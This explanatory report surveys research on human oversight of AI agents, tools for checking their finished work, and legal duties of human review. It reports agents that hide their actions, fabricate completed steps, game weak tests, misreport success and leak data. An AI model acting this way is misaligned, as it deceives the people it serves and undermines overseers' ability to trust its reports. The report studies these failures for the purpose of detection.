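| Algorithmic adherence | The user assumes that a capable agent is also safe | A participant supplied the information and expected the AI to do the rest |
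| Vigilance degradation | Good experiences make the user less careful | A teacher who used to believe in checking AI two or three times decided that this one "was just fine" |

The researchers think these patterns reinforce each other. People check a useful agent less, nothing seems to go wrong, and eventually they leave the judgement to the agent. This is plausible, but the comments can't establish it. The researchers quote them to illustrate the patterns and don't show that people who thought this way missed more deceptions than others did.

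Tunnelling has the most support. Only 24 per cent of the people who saw the opening disclaimer said they had noticed it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found something similar with an honest agent on manipulative websites, which used tricks such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of the agent doing eight others. While watching, several looked only at the item the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Overall, participants reported noticing no manipulation 66 per cent of the time when they watched the agent, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone.

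Yet the watchers avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 tasks and less often in only two. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. So people can prevent harm without working out what is wrong, if the agent visibly does something they don't expect.

### Where technical experts did worse

In HAT-Lab, IT and coding professionals noticed fewer deceptions than other participants did. With only the disclaimer, they noticed something in 6.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 9.6 per cent for everyone else. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, while 8.1 per cent of the others did. When it misjudged a job applicant's code, 9.1 per cent of the professionals and 13.5 per cent of the others noticed.

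Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They suggest that professionals use their knowledge to judge an agent's output but take for granted how the agent arrived at it. A programmer might check that the suggested code works without asking where the package came from.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. If everyone in the disclaimer group did three tasks each, the professionals noticed something in 14 of 207 tasks and the others in 33 of 342, and chance could easily produce that difference. The researchers also steered people with relevant expertise towards the coding and medical tasks, so the two groups did not do the same mix of work. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate did significantly worse than those without one (4.6 against 10.7 per cent), but an advanced degree is not the same as expertise in the task.

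Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the opposite with a coding agent that made mistakes but did not deceive. Each of the 36 participants used it to write six short Python functions, two of which had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Beginners found and fixed 16.7 per cent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result agrees with the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions.

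In both of those experiments, the error was in something the experts knew how to judge. Some of the HAT-Lab deceptions concerned other things, such as where a package came from. That might explain why technical knowledge didn't help, but not why professionals would do worse than other people, if they really did.

### Being wary and checking the right thing

Before the HAT-Lab tasks, 76 per cent of participants said they often checked AI output, and 75 per cent were confident that they could spot problems. Neither answer predicted who would notice a deception. Participants who said they often checked noticed something in 8.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 8.2 per cent for those who said they checked less often.

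Li and colleagues describe a gap between awareness and action. Their main example is the medical task, which participants rated as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, although they noticed only 7.3 per cent of the deceptions in it. But participants gave this rating after the researchers had told them about the manipulation, so it shows that they understood the danger once they knew about it, not that they recognised it while working and carried on.

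People may also check the AI's work in ways that can't expose the error. One HAT-Lab participant trusted the AI with the logic and looked only for "simple syntax errors". Dissanayake and colleagues traced participants' checks step by step in the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, the participant did more than run the compulsory tests. In 35, a check targeted at the task's requirements produced evidence of the defect, but the participant misread it in five of these. Participants fixed the defect in 28 tasks. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases.

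In one of these tasks, the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. A person who never tried a refund would miss the defect, however often they checked.

Li and colleagues argue that a sceptical "security mindset" protects people. Participants who said they had little trust in the agent during a task noticed a problem 23.2 per cent of the time, compared with 7.0 per cent for the rest. But they reported their trust after the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered it. Trust measured beforehand is better evidence, and it differed only slightly between the groups. People who noticed at least one deception started with an average trust of 3.68 out of 5, and those who noticed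 none started with 3.96.

### Warnings that interrupt the task

HAT-Lab compared the disclaimer with two stronger warnings: a small reminder beside every reply from the agent, and an alert that appeared when the output was suspicious and stopped the task until the user acknowledged it. People noticed something in 20 per cent of tasks with the reminder and 25 per cent with the alert. They correctly identified the problem in 17.2 per cent of tasks with the alert, compared with 2.7 per cent with the disclaimer.

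The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Researching a question on the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each error was to check. The cover letter had an odd spelling that a reader could see at a glance, and an invented citation is quick to look up. A wrong taxi fare looks like any other fare, so the user would have to find the real price elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore recommend warnings that interrupt people, because someone absorbed in a task overlooks a passive notice. They also recommend that the warnings make checking easy, for example by showing where the information came from.

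The recommendation is sensible, but the researchers did not measure how much effort each check took. The samples are also small. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60, which fit the reported percentages. If the tables are right, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the 40 per cent for cover letters is about eight people.

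The alert also helped users detect the problem, as the coloured light helped doctors in Qazi's second trial. It appeared when something was wrong, so a user who believed it would have been right. In ordinary use, software would first have to recognise the suspicious output, and people would tire of frequent false alarms, as they do of permission prompts.

Warnings can also backfire. People who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the deception often trusted AI more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

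### What experience teaches

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab for training, like a flight simulator, so that people can safely practise with a deceptive agent. In the groups with the reminder or the alert, over 90 per cent of the people who had noticed a deception said they would be more cautious in future. These people had done best, and those who had noticed nothing were less likely to say they would be more cautious. The researchers did not test anyone again later, so the study does not show whether people got better at detecting deception.

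Users who have been misled may not stay cautious. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports that users become more cautious after encountering deceptive information from ChatGPT, but come to trust it more when they see advantages in using it.

Employers have long used a similar method against phishing, sending staff fake scam emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues measured its effect in a randomised experiment with over 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. Over eight months and ten fake emails, training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later fake email, but they may have been more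 careful to begin with.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found signs in the records of 19,341 university employees that training with fake phishing emails can do harm. After allowing for some people always clicking more than others, they estimated that clicking on one fake email and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. Lessons that explained how to report a suspicious email, or that drew attention to its emotional appeal, largely removed the effect.

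The coding experiment was more encouraging. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent, although practice may explain some of the gain. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent.

Participants' extra care after a single failure seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at most.

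### Deception and honest mistakes

A compromised agent can hide evidence of what it did. In HAT-Lab's email task, the agent sent private information to an outsider and then deleted the messages that would have revealed this. An honest agent that makes a mistake may leave a failed test, an inconsistency or an error message, like the one in the log behind the heat-pump report. Participants in the coding experiment readily identified faulty code when a failed test pointed to it.

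A deceiver can also select the most convincing lie. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people judge news headlines or trivia before and after seeing feedback from GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Explanations for false verdicts changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, though they had less effect when their reasoning was logically invalid. The researchers had generated several explanations for each verdict and filtered them for quality, as a deliberate deceiver might. An agent that makes an honest mistake does not choose among errors, although training for human approval can also make wrong answers more persuasive.

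The 8.6 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often people notice accidental fabrications. It may also overstate how often they would notice a determined attacker, who could adapt to each user. The HAT-Lab deceptions were fixed in advance, and some left visible oddities.

The findings on attention and checking are more likely to apply to both compromised and honest agents. People followed an honest agent's path through a website without looking at the alternatives, and they felt confident about an honest agent's faulty code after checks that could not have exposed the fault. Making checks easier should also help with both kinds of agent, since a reader can look up an invented citation in the same way. The apparent disadvantage of experts is less likely to apply to honest agents, because skilled programmers did better with the honest agent.

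A user who suspects an honest mistake can ask the agent for its log or the file behind a number, and may find the error there. If someone has tampered with the agent, the log and file could also be false, so the user needs a record that the agent could not alter.

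## Checking an agent's work after it has finished

Most of the record of a finished run has no bearing on whether the answer is right, even if nobody has tampered with it. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs in which agents used a web browser to carry out a request, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. On average, the agents took 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but only about 3 of the steps and 2 of the pages held evidence that a person would need to check the answer. The other steps included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Sorting the steps took two researchers about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per run.

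### Logs, links and summaries

A full log records what the agent saw at each step, its reasoning and its action. It usually contains the evidence of a fabrication, but the reader has to find it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a browsing agent that displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and used its own estimate. Only three users noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

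Much of a log is also the agent's own description of its actions, which can be as wrong as its final answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to a restaurant order. The user believed the log, but the basket contained only two items.

Source links are shorter, but they often lead to a page that looks different from the one the agent used. If the agent filtered apartments by location and sorted them by price, a person who follows the link may see the unfiltered list and have to repeat the search. A link also doesn't prove that the agent read the page, as with the survey in the heat-pump report.

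The agent's own summary is the easiest account of its work to read and the least reliable. Zhang and colleagues describe a summary that explains how the agent found a product meeting every condition, when it never applied the right filters. A plausible summary can also discourage checking, like the one-sided explanations that persuaded people without informing them.

In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain.

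### Showing people the evidence

Zhang, Hwang and Nam built HANSEL to show people the few pages that an agent's answer relied on, as they appeared when the agent used them. The software first converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps. A language model, GPT-5.4, then uses the question, the answer and the list to select those pages and the relevant details on each. Finally, HANSEL opens the live pages, repeats the agent's searches and filter settings, and highlights the details in red.

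In the Detroit example, the agent chose the right filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city. A user can see the wrong location highlighted on the page and correct it there without starting again.

GPT-5.4 selected 86 per cent of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and about 80 per cent of the pages it selected were ones they had marked. Sixteen per cent of the details it extracted were invalid, including some that did not appear on the page.

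Fourteen people each checked an agent's answers to eight tasks, using HANSEL for four of them. For the other four, they had the agent's answer, source links and the full log. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task, could search the web, and had to submit the right answer, whether it was the agent's or their own.

HANSEL made checking faster and easier. When people submitted a right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, and rated the effort at 2.9 out of 7 instead of 4.4. Without HANSEL, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser.

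Accuracy was 82.1 per cent with HANSEL and 75.0 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (67.9 per cent) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (60.7 per cent) without it. Yet their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 without it. Some participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether it had taken them correctly.

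In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved display, which linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log, with 12 new participants. Accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. One possible reason is that the new display showed a green tick beside every requirement marked as met in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong.

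In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had better results with a diagram of the finished run, in which each box is a step and each line shows where its data went. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that each contained an error, either in the agent's work or in its instructions.

| Added display | Wrong results handled correctly without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| HANSEL's live pages | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
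| Requirements linked to the log | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Diagram of the run | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The numbers in the first two rows are calculated from the reported averages. The rows can't be compared directly, because HANSEL's users had to supply the right answer, while participants in the other studies only had to recognise that something was wrong. The diagram study also included no successful runs, so it can't show whether the diagram made people reject sound work.

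The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the process. In one run, the agent sent relevant news articles to a spreadsheet and irrelevant ones to a chat channel, the reverse of what the user needed. Five of six people noticed with the diagram, and one of six without it. In another run, the agent accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European. Three of six people noticed with the diagram, and two of six without it. An invented sales figure is more like the fictional place, because the step that wrote it would look the same in the diagram as one that wrote a real figure.

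People who looked only at the output judged the run correctly in one of ten reviews. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, did so in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so more careful people may simply have made more comparisons. One participant who missed an error had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the agent had done the job.

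HANSEL could expose some fabrications because it would have no supporting page to show. In one run, an agent named a bar near a museum from what it called "domain knowledge", without visiting any page that supported the answer. An empty display would make this obvious. In the heat-pump report, however, the manager would have to notice that one page was missing among forty sources. HANSEL also leaves out pages that failed to load, so the manager would not see the error message for the survey.

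### Which decisions deserve attention

In a long job, an agent makes many choices that its final answer doesn't mention. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that users should verify any choice that affects the goal, the limits they set or the meaning of the result, even if the choice was reasonable. For example, an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset may change which population the results describe.

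They built a benchmark to test whether language models can find such decisions in software projects and point to the evidence. In one part, they removed requirements from a specification, and the model has to identify which of the program's behaviours the specification no longer covers. In another, they changed five behaviours of a program in ways that its existing tests did not detect, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match. The third part uses records of real coding sessions that stop just before the user objected to a decision, and the model has to identify that decision.

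In the third part, eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions when given the original record. The range rose to 37 to 61 per cent when ordinary software first grouped each request with the actions and response that followed. With the original record, the average for three of the models fell from 67 per cent on the shortest third of inputs to 42 per cent on the longest third.

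The researchers identified important decisions by users' objections, so this part of the benchmark omits any that users never noticed, which are the ones an absent user most needs help with.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, a check of the connection to an online service had passed only because Codex reused a saved response. The review found no live request in the records, and Codex told the user that the connection remained unverified. Without the review, Codex had not disclosed the problem. These five selected cases show that the method can work, but they don't establish how often it does.

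### Agents that report success without checking

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's false claim to have completed a task. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no record of one. The agent has fabricated a step, and the customer may not discover this until the money fails to arrive.

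Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 failed. The agent falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of the failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of the failed retail tasks, but only 3 per cent of the failed telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the agent's fix had worked. This may explain the difference, but Advani notes that more settings of this kind would be needed to establish the cause.

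Other models did not reliably detect these fabrications by reading the conversation. Advani tried five models with several sets of instructions, and none reached an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The models tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished, even when they had the full task specification. A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in labelled conversations, reached 0.83.

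*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that uses automated tests, rather than the agent's own judgment, to determine when the work is done. A language model first turns the goal into a series of stages, each with a test that a computer can run. An auditing step rejects the plan if the tests seem to leave out part of the goal. The agent then works through the stages in short sessions, and software runs each test. The agent can continue if the test passes, but if it keeps failing, the system stops the run without reporting success.

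Deng proves that a report of "done" must be true under three assumptions:

- A test passes only if its condition really holds.
- The software allows "done" only after every test on the way has run and passed.
- The conditions together guarantee the goal: *g*₁ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ … ∧ *g*ₙ ⇒ *G*.

The proof is that if the run is done, every test has passed, so every condition holds, and therefore the goal *G* holds. The third assumption is the weak point, because a language model writes the plan. In an early trial, the user asked for a function that rejects several kinds of unsafe file path. The plan included only one test, which checked that the function could raise an error. The agent passed it with a one-line check and reported success, although the function did not do what the user had asked.

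The main experiment covered 20 small programming tasks and 50 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Three models attempted each task five times with a ten-minute limit. Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its failures and tries again, and StateFlow, which moves an agent through stages without enforcing the tests.

| Outcome of 1,050 runs | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
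|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and reported success | about 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Falsely reported success | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Stopped without success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Succeeded but did not report it | 32 | 199 | 6 |

Deng reports 85 successes for Goal-Autopilot in one place, which would make the outcomes add up to 1,055. But the separate percentages for the two groups of tasks imply 80 successes, which would make the total 1,050.

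The 0.95 per cent is a share of all runs, including the many that never reported success. A user who is told "done" needs to know how often such reports are false, which was about 11 per cent of the time for Goal-Autopilot and nearly half the time for the other two designs. This is still a large improvement, but Goal-Autopilot solved none of the SWE-bench Lite problems, and all five of its reports of success on them were false.

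Goal-Autopilot also avoided many false reports by not starting work. In 866 of the 928 runs that stopped, the auditing step had rejected the plan before the agent did anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the rule about "done" contributes on its own. In an earlier pilot, the auditing step blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct work. Deng, the paper's only author, was testing his own design, so replication by others would be particularly useful.

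Deng argues that stopping is the safer way to fail when nobody is watching, because someone can resume the work later. For a similar reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But a system that stops in 88 per cent of runs leaves most of the work to people.

### When reading the record is enough

Another model can sometimes judge an agent's work just by reading it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested when this works by having an agent repeatedly edit a sign-up website. In one task, the agent had to increase sign-ups, as measured by a hidden simulation of users. In the other, the page had to meet five stated requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text.

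An evaluator decided whether to keep each change. In some runs, the evaluator accepted the agent's own report. In others, a stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files and the exact changes. In a third set, the evaluator kept only changes that improved the actual measure of success.

When the measure was hidden, four of the nine changes that the reading model accepted (0.44) reduced sign-ups. For example, the model approved a redesigned banner with a list of benefits, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy. The model also rejected three of the eight changes that helped. It could read everything on the page, but nothing there showed how the simulated users would respond.

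When success was visible in the page itself, the same model wrongly credited progress at a rate of 0.00. Relying on the agent's own reports gave rates of 0.56 when the measure of success was hidden and 0.50 when it was visible. In the sign-up task, the agent had claimed an improvement after every change.

This small pilot had three repetitions of six changes for each arrangement, and it used a formula to simulate users. A hidden measure can also be poor. The simulation rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which could fill a real website with fake accounts.

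The models in Advani's experiment did badly even with the task specification, so knowing the requirements isn't always enough. They had to infer from a conversation whether a database had changed, whereas Park and Choi's model could compare the requirements with the finished page. Reading seems to be enough when the reader has the product itself and can check each requirement by finding or counting something in it.

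Some tasks come with tests of this kind. A computer can check whether a program builds and passes its tests, whether a file exists, or whether each step of a formal proof follows. But these tests cover only what someone thought to include, as the altered programs in Sun and colleagues' benchmark show. To check a refund or a booking, someone can query the company's database. A new website's effect on sales doesn't appear in the agent's work, so someone has to measure it afterwards.

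There is seldom a test that can check a whole report or spreadsheet. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriHarness* that running the agent again and comparing the answers is a poor substitute. They had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong in 34 per cent of cases. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74 per cent of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47 per cent.

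Results were better when the same model checked individual claims against the source files. In one illustration, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and a third takes it from the final version. The version history shows which to use. All three give the amount in dollars, and only the source file shows that it should be in euros. Across five benchmarks, choosing the best attempt this way raised average scores by about four points over a single attempt, and correcting it raised them by about six.

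An agent's instructions for the heat-pump report could include a similar test, with software rejecting the report until every figure appeared in a page the agent had saved. That would probably catch the invented 14.2 per cent but not the misattributed German price figure. To catch the German figure, the software would also have to compare the surrounding words, as the provenance checker does for research papers, or a person would have to read the source.

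## What legal duties of human review ask of people

A company can choose whether to have someone read the source behind the German price figure, but in some fields the law now requires people to review what an AI system produces. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor and override certain systems. A court rule in Florida makes anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations. Utah lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments on condition that doctors review its decisions, closely at first and then less often.

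### Five abilities under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

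- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar

Only the first item is directly about noticing problems. The powers to override and stop the system don't help an overseer who hasn't noticed one.

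Suppose an employer uses software to rank 400 job applicants, and the software's summary of one CV leaves out a welding certificate. The recruiter has read the manual, taken a course on automation bias and learned what the scores mean. The recruiter can also change the ranking or switch the software off. The recruiter therefore has all five abilities listed in Article 14, but nothing on the screen gives a reason to check this applicant. The recruiter would have to open the CV to catch the omission, and Article 14 doesn't specify how many CVs to open.

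Article 14 also does not penalise the recruiter for missing the certificate. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 26 requires the deployer (here the employer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history. It also argues that the division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider has to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but the bias also depends on their working conditions, which the deployer largely controls. An employer who gives the recruiter an hour to review 400 applicants makes over-reliance likely, however good the provider's warnings are.

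Awareness of the bias is also a weak safeguard. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had all learned to evaluate AI output critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores. A regulator could confirm that overseers had attended a course, but would find it much harder to tell whether they stayed aware of the bias when busy.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each notices half of the false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter will get past both. If both find the same faces hard to tell apart, or the second tends to agree with the first, more will get through. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider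 two checks disproportionate.

### Which systems it covers, and when

Annex III of the Act lists standalone high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Software that grades students' work, like the system the Greek teachers thought they were checking, falls under education. The annex also covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps lawyers write briefs or an agent that reports on the heat-pump market. Most of the fabrications that courts and newspapers have exposed so far would therefore fall outside Article 14.

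No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same start date. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

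Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one purpose of the delay was to give companies standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. These could define "effectively overseen" more precisely. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require providers to run a trial with planted errors, then report how many errors the overseers caught and how many correct outputs they rejected.

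### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader case against such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then cause harm of their own by making flawed algorithms look acceptable.

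For example, a government agency may want to use software that wrongly flags some benefit claims as fraud. Critics object, so the agency promises that an official will review every flag. This overcomes the objection, and the agency buys the software. If the official then misses most of the wrong flags, claimants are hardly better off than with no review. But the software is in use, and the agency and its supplier can blame the official for the mistakes.

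Green proposes requiring institutions to justify the software before they use it. An agency would need to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the proposal. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on an official who has to spot errors case by case.

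Defenders of a duty of oversight reply that it also makes someone responsible. A named person must have the authority to stop the system, and anyone harmed by a decision has someone to ask about it. The duty can also push companies to design better systems. Article 14 supports this defence because it requires providers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. In principle, if nobody can oversee a system, its provider has broken the law.

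The evidence supports Green on oversight as organisations commonly practise it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and an official who had to approve hundreds of flags might do no better. But how well people oversee a system depends on what they are shown. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people caught far more planted errors when they were shown paragraphs from the source than when they were shown an AI's explanation. Better design can therefore make a duty of oversight achievable, and a law that leads companies to show the source would do some good.

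The disagreement then depends on whether anyone measures how well reviewers catch errors. If a regulator accepts a stop button and a training certificate as proof of effective oversight, Green's objection holds, because the company gains legitimacy without catching more errors. If the regulator asks for a detection rate, the duty moves closer to Green's own proposal that evidence should come first.

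### Florida's duty to check citations

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) is much narrower. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in the state, whether a lawyer or a person acting without one, has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

Signers already had to represent that they had read the document and that there were good grounds to support it. The words "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" qualify the statement about good grounds, but not the new statement about citations. On a plain reading, a lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot has still made a false representation if a cited case doesn't exist. Sincerity may still affect the penalty, since the court can choose whether to impose one and how severe to make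 it.

The signer knows to look up each citation and check that the name, court and date match. They can do this without judging how reliable the AI tool is, and they know when they have finished, unlike someone told to watch for "unexpected performance".

The rule is also easier to enforce, because a judge or an opponent can repeat the search and get the same answer. The court may then act on its own initiative or at a party's request, after hearing from the signer. It can reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case or order payment of the other side's legal fees, among other sanctions. A regulator enforcing Article 14 against the maker of the recruitment software would instead have to assess the interface, the instructions and whether a typical recruiter could have noticed the missing certificate.

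The text of the rule doesn't mention AI. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had issued orders requiring filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. Florida's Supreme Court replaced these orders with the new rule and barred courts from imposing similar requirements. Leaving AI out of the rule avoids the difficulty in the Nebraska case, where the court never established whether AI had produced the false citations. A judge can check whether a cited case exists but usually can't check what a lawyer discloses about software.

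The extent of the duty depends on what "accurately cited" means. The UNC Law Library reports that Lexis, one of the main legal databases, plans to sort suspected hallucinations in court opinions into four labeled kinds. The Florida rule's wording fits some of these kinds better than others.

| Error | How to find it | Does the Florida rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Look it up | Yes |
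| Invented case name with a real but unrelated citation | Look it up and compare the names | Yes |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the decision for the words | Probably |
| Invented holding from a real case | Read the decision | Unclear |

A hurried lawyer can still get the second check wrong. UNC Law Library notes that both major databases have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation. Someone who clicked such a link might not notice that it had opened a different case.

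The last row includes the hardest errors to find, such as the one in the Fivehouse brief. The older requirement of good grounds may cover these, but only to the best of the signer's knowledge. A lawyer short of time might do only the check that the new rule describes, so the rule could reduce the number of invented cases but not the number of misread ones.

The signature also doesn't prove that anyone did the search. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers skipped the firm's own verification rule, and a signer in Florida can also skip the check. The Florida rule makes the consequences worse if someone finds out, and it will usually be the opponent or the court who does. UNC Law Library describes sorting out hallucinations as a burden on court staff and takes the Florida amendment as a sign of that burden.

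Few other fields could copy the rule exactly. It works because almost every decision a lawyer would cite is in a searchable collection, and no such collection exists for facts about heat-pump sales. A company could still require a similar check, in which whoever signs off a report confirms that each cited page exists and contains the figure. Like the software test for saved pages, this would catch invented figures but not misattributed ones.

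### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The app takes pictures of a patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates an "acne severity score" (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor.

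*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by doctors. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Up to the 500th patient, doctors review decisions after the system issues the prescription. From then on, they check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described the second stage slightly differently, as covering roughly the next 500 patients.

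The stages specify how many cases a doctor looks at and when. At each stage, the doctor has much the same task of judging whether the treatment suits the patient. A doctor with the same photographs and answers as the AI system could notice that it had misjudged the severity, but would probably also miss an allergy that the patient forgot to mention.

Each stage leaves doctors less able to protect the patient by noticing a mistake. In the first stage, the doctor can stop a wrong prescription. In the second, the patient may already have used the cream, and the doctor can only correct the treatment. In the third, most patients' prescriptions never reach a reviewing doctor. The weekly check-ins can also catch mistakes, since the company passes patients who aren't improving to a clinician. This is a reasonable safeguard when a treatment just doesn't work, but a poorer one when a skin disease was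 misdiagnosed at the start.

The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. It also forbids terms of service that disclaim liability for medical harm caused by the AI's outputs. This partly answers Green's worry about blame, because the company can't use those terms to shift the cost of a bad prescription to patients. The contract states that the arrangement is not an endorsement by the state. The company sends the state monthly reports on matters such as the number of patients and their outcomes.

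### What a clean record rules out

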